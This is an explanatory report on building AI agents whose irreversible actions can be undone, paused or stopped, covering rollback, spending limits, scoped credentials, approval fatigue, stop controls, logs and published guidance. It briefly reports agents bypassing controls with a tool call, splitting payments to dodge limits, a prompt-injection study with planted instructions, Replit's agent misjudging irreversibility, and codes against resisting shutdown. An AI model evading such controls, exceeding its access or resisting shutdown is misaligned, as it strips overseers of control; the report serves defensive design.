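STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud software, offers some evidence that undo can make agents more useful as well as safer. According to *POLAR* (2026), one STRATUS agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if a repair makes matters worse. Its developers reported that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of tests. The comparison covered the whole system, so undo may account for only part of the improvement.

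Most agents still lack anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memories, describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined, with rollback of effects on the outside world rarer still. One reason is that the agent has to save the information needed to undo an action when it acts. For example, a payment is much harder to find and reverse later if the agent didn't keep the bank's reference number.

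A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. The email service could hold the 8,000 messages for an hour, the bank could release payments the next morning, and the old provider could keep the deleted database for 30 days. Delays are easy to add, but they hold up urgent work and keep personal data for longer than customers may want. They also protect a company only if someone checks before they end, so a one-hour delay on a Saturday night requires someone to be watching then.

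A daily spending limit works even when no one is watching. A limit on each payment wouldn't be enough by itself, because an agent could split a $10,000 payment into ten smaller ones. The furniture maker could also limit emails sent or records deleted, for example to 100 deletions an hour. Legitimate large jobs then have to wait for someone to raise the limit. Limits also don't prevent small but serious mistakes, like deleting the one record that a court has ordered the company to keep.

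### Credentials and approval

The agent needs permission to read the old database but not to delete it. It could have one credential for reading the old records, another for writing to the new database and a third for payments, each lasting only as long as its part of the job. If something looks wrong with the payments, someone can revoke the payment credential and let the copying continue. Setting this up takes work, and revoking a credential doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A credential that expires mid-batch can also cause the kind of abrupt stop that designers want to avoid.

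Microsoft engineers who spent a year running an agent that maintains cloud systems assume it will eventually do the wrong thing. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) argues that an agent could bypass a control within its reach with a single tool call. The engineers still want human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but they point out that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still running the system manually.

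Waghmare and Sufi's second experiment gives some idea of how many approvals this could mean. They used recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and 949 runs with planted malicious instructions to work out where different rules would have paused the agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the attacked runs.

| Rule for pausing | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 |
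|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| For anything except reading | 1,895 | 18 |
| By class, treating web access after reading data as a possible leak | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule paused 11 more harmful actions than the second and needed only nine more requests. That is a good tradeoff, but the rule paused all 11 only because it treated web access as a possible leak. The recordings also came from one fairly old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody saw the requests, and a pause prevents an attack only if the person refuses.

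Under the last rule, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without asking for approval. People who receive many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading them. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That can be reasonable for editing code, which is easy to restore, but it is a poor way to supervise payments.

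Companies can make approvals more meaningful by asking for fewer of them. Suppose 37 of the furniture maker's 40 invoices match an order, list a known bank account and fall within the spending limit. If the agent pays those automatically, a manager can spend ten minutes on the other three instead of a few seconds on each of 40. The manager could also approve the email's text, the list of recipients and a trial batch of 50 instead of 8,000 separate messages.

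The request should also state what would happen if the action were a mistake. *POLAR* describes a system that plans a sequence of recovery steps and shows it to people before they approve the action. An approval should apply only to the exact action shown, so that the agent can't change the bank account afterwards. The company could also test its reviewers with fake requests that they should refuse. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

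### Stopping halfway through the move

Halting the agent may do little harm or a great deal, depending on when it happens.

| When the agent stops | What it leaves behind | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| After copying 5,000 of 8,000 records | The old database is complete and still in use | Resume later or delete the copy |
| During the switch | The website can't take orders | Finish the switch or reverse it quickly |
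| After paying an invoice but before recording it | The invoice looks unpaid | Check with the bank before paying |
| After sending 3,000 of 8,000 emails | Some customers have links and others don't | Send only the missing emails |

Finishing the switch can be better than stopping partway. Suppose the switch needs 10 more minutes, reversing it would take two hours, and the shop loses $3,000 for every hour it can't take orders. Finishing would cost $500 and reversing would cost $6,000. Then an alert goes off because the agent may be corrupting records, which would cost $50,000 to repair if people let it finish. Finishing is still cheaper on average if the chance that the agent is corrupting records is below 11 percent. But if the alert is that the agent may be sending customers' details to a stranger, someone should stop it immediately, because nobody can recall the data.

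An agent therefore needs at least two stop controls. One tells it to finish the current batch and pause at the next safe point, and the other revokes its credentials immediately. A separate program should decide what counts as a safe point, set a time limit of perhaps two minutes, and cut the agent off if it hasn't paused by then. Otherwise, a faulty agent could keep working indefinitely because it might never classify any point as safe. The best designs also make the immediate stop less harmful. If the agent copies records in small batches while the website keeps using the old database, an abrupt halt would matter during only a few minutes of the job.

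To let someone else take over, the agent has to keep a log that it can add to but not change. For each step, the log should contain:

- what the agent is about to do, with a unique number for the step;
- the earlier value, or the location of the snapshot;
- the result, including any reference number from the bank or email service;
- how to undo or compensate for the step, and by when.

The agent must write the first entry before it acts. If the log contains "about to pay invoice 114" but no result, whoever takes over knows to check with the bank. The unique number also helps, because many payment services ignore a repeated request with the same number. Stripe, for example, returns the original result instead of charging again. But it may discard the number after a day, so an agent that restarts on Monday can't rely on it for a payment made on Friday.

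A backup system or a member of staff then has to take over anything that can't wait, such as website orders, help for customers whose new accounts don't work, and bills due that day. If the agent had already scheduled 5,000 emails for the next morning, halting it wouldn't cancel them, so the backup must be able to hold them at the email service. The backup needs its own credentials because the agent's may no longer work. It also shouldn't depend on the same model, which may be what people have shut down. H.R. 9917 mentions moving work to a backup or an earlier version only as a measure for regulators to consider, so companies shouldn't assume that a model's provider will have either ready.

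The backup can be much simpler than the agent. A program that takes customers' orders and queues everything else for staff would be enough for a furniture maker over a weekend, though not for a hospital that relied on an agent to monitor its patients. The company should also practice by halting the agent at random moments on a copy of the system and asking someone to finish the job using only the log.

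### Guidance from Singapore, Anthropic and Microsoft

Governments and companies have begun to publish guidance on irreversible actions, but they differ in how much they leave to the agent's judgment.

| Guidance | Before an irreversible action | Requirement or preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (January 2026) | A person gives approval at a set checkpoint | Written as a fixed step, but voluntary for companies |
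| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Claude takes special care and considers pausing | Preference |
| Microsoft's draft code (September 2026) | The model discloses lasting operations before running them | Requirement, but not yet in use |

Singapore's minister for digital development announced the framework at Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Fintech News Singapore explains that it recommends organizations define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible one such as a payment. Computer Weekly lists automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, among the risks the framework addresses. This matters because a checkpoint provides little protection if the reviewer always agrees. However, the framework is non-binding, according to Conventus Law.

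Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, relies more on judgment. It asks Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, and advises that a pause for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. It also encourages Claude to avoid needless waiting on long tasks, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. This approach is close to the economists' argument about the value of waiting, and it should produce fewer pointless requests than a fixed rule. But it depends on the model recognizing which actions are irreversible, and Replit's agent got that wrong even after it had acted. Anthropic is much firmer about shutdown itself, and asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to stop it.

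Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter as written. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes its main rules for agents. A model must never resist shutdown, and when it works autonomously, it must stop at an agreed condition and get new authorization before continuing. It should have only the access it needs, and must disclose durable operations before they run. It must also fail at a task rather than seriously violate the code. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects this last rule to concern that AI can take dangerous steps to finish a job.

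The draft doesn't yet affect any model. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to publish a revised version toward the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. The revision could explain how a model should fail, because an agent that abandons the furniture maker's switch halfway would obey the rule but leave the shop unable to take orders.

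None of these documents requires agents to be able to undo their work. The closest legal requirement, the safe-state rule in the EU's AI Act, doesn't apply yet and wouldn't cover the furniture maker's agent.

Many products don't yet meet a basic standard for stopping. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents. For several that can act autonomously, the researchers found no documented way to stop a run in progress, and some business platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once. A company can test a product it has bought by asking the vendor to halt one agent mid-task and show what the agent left behind.
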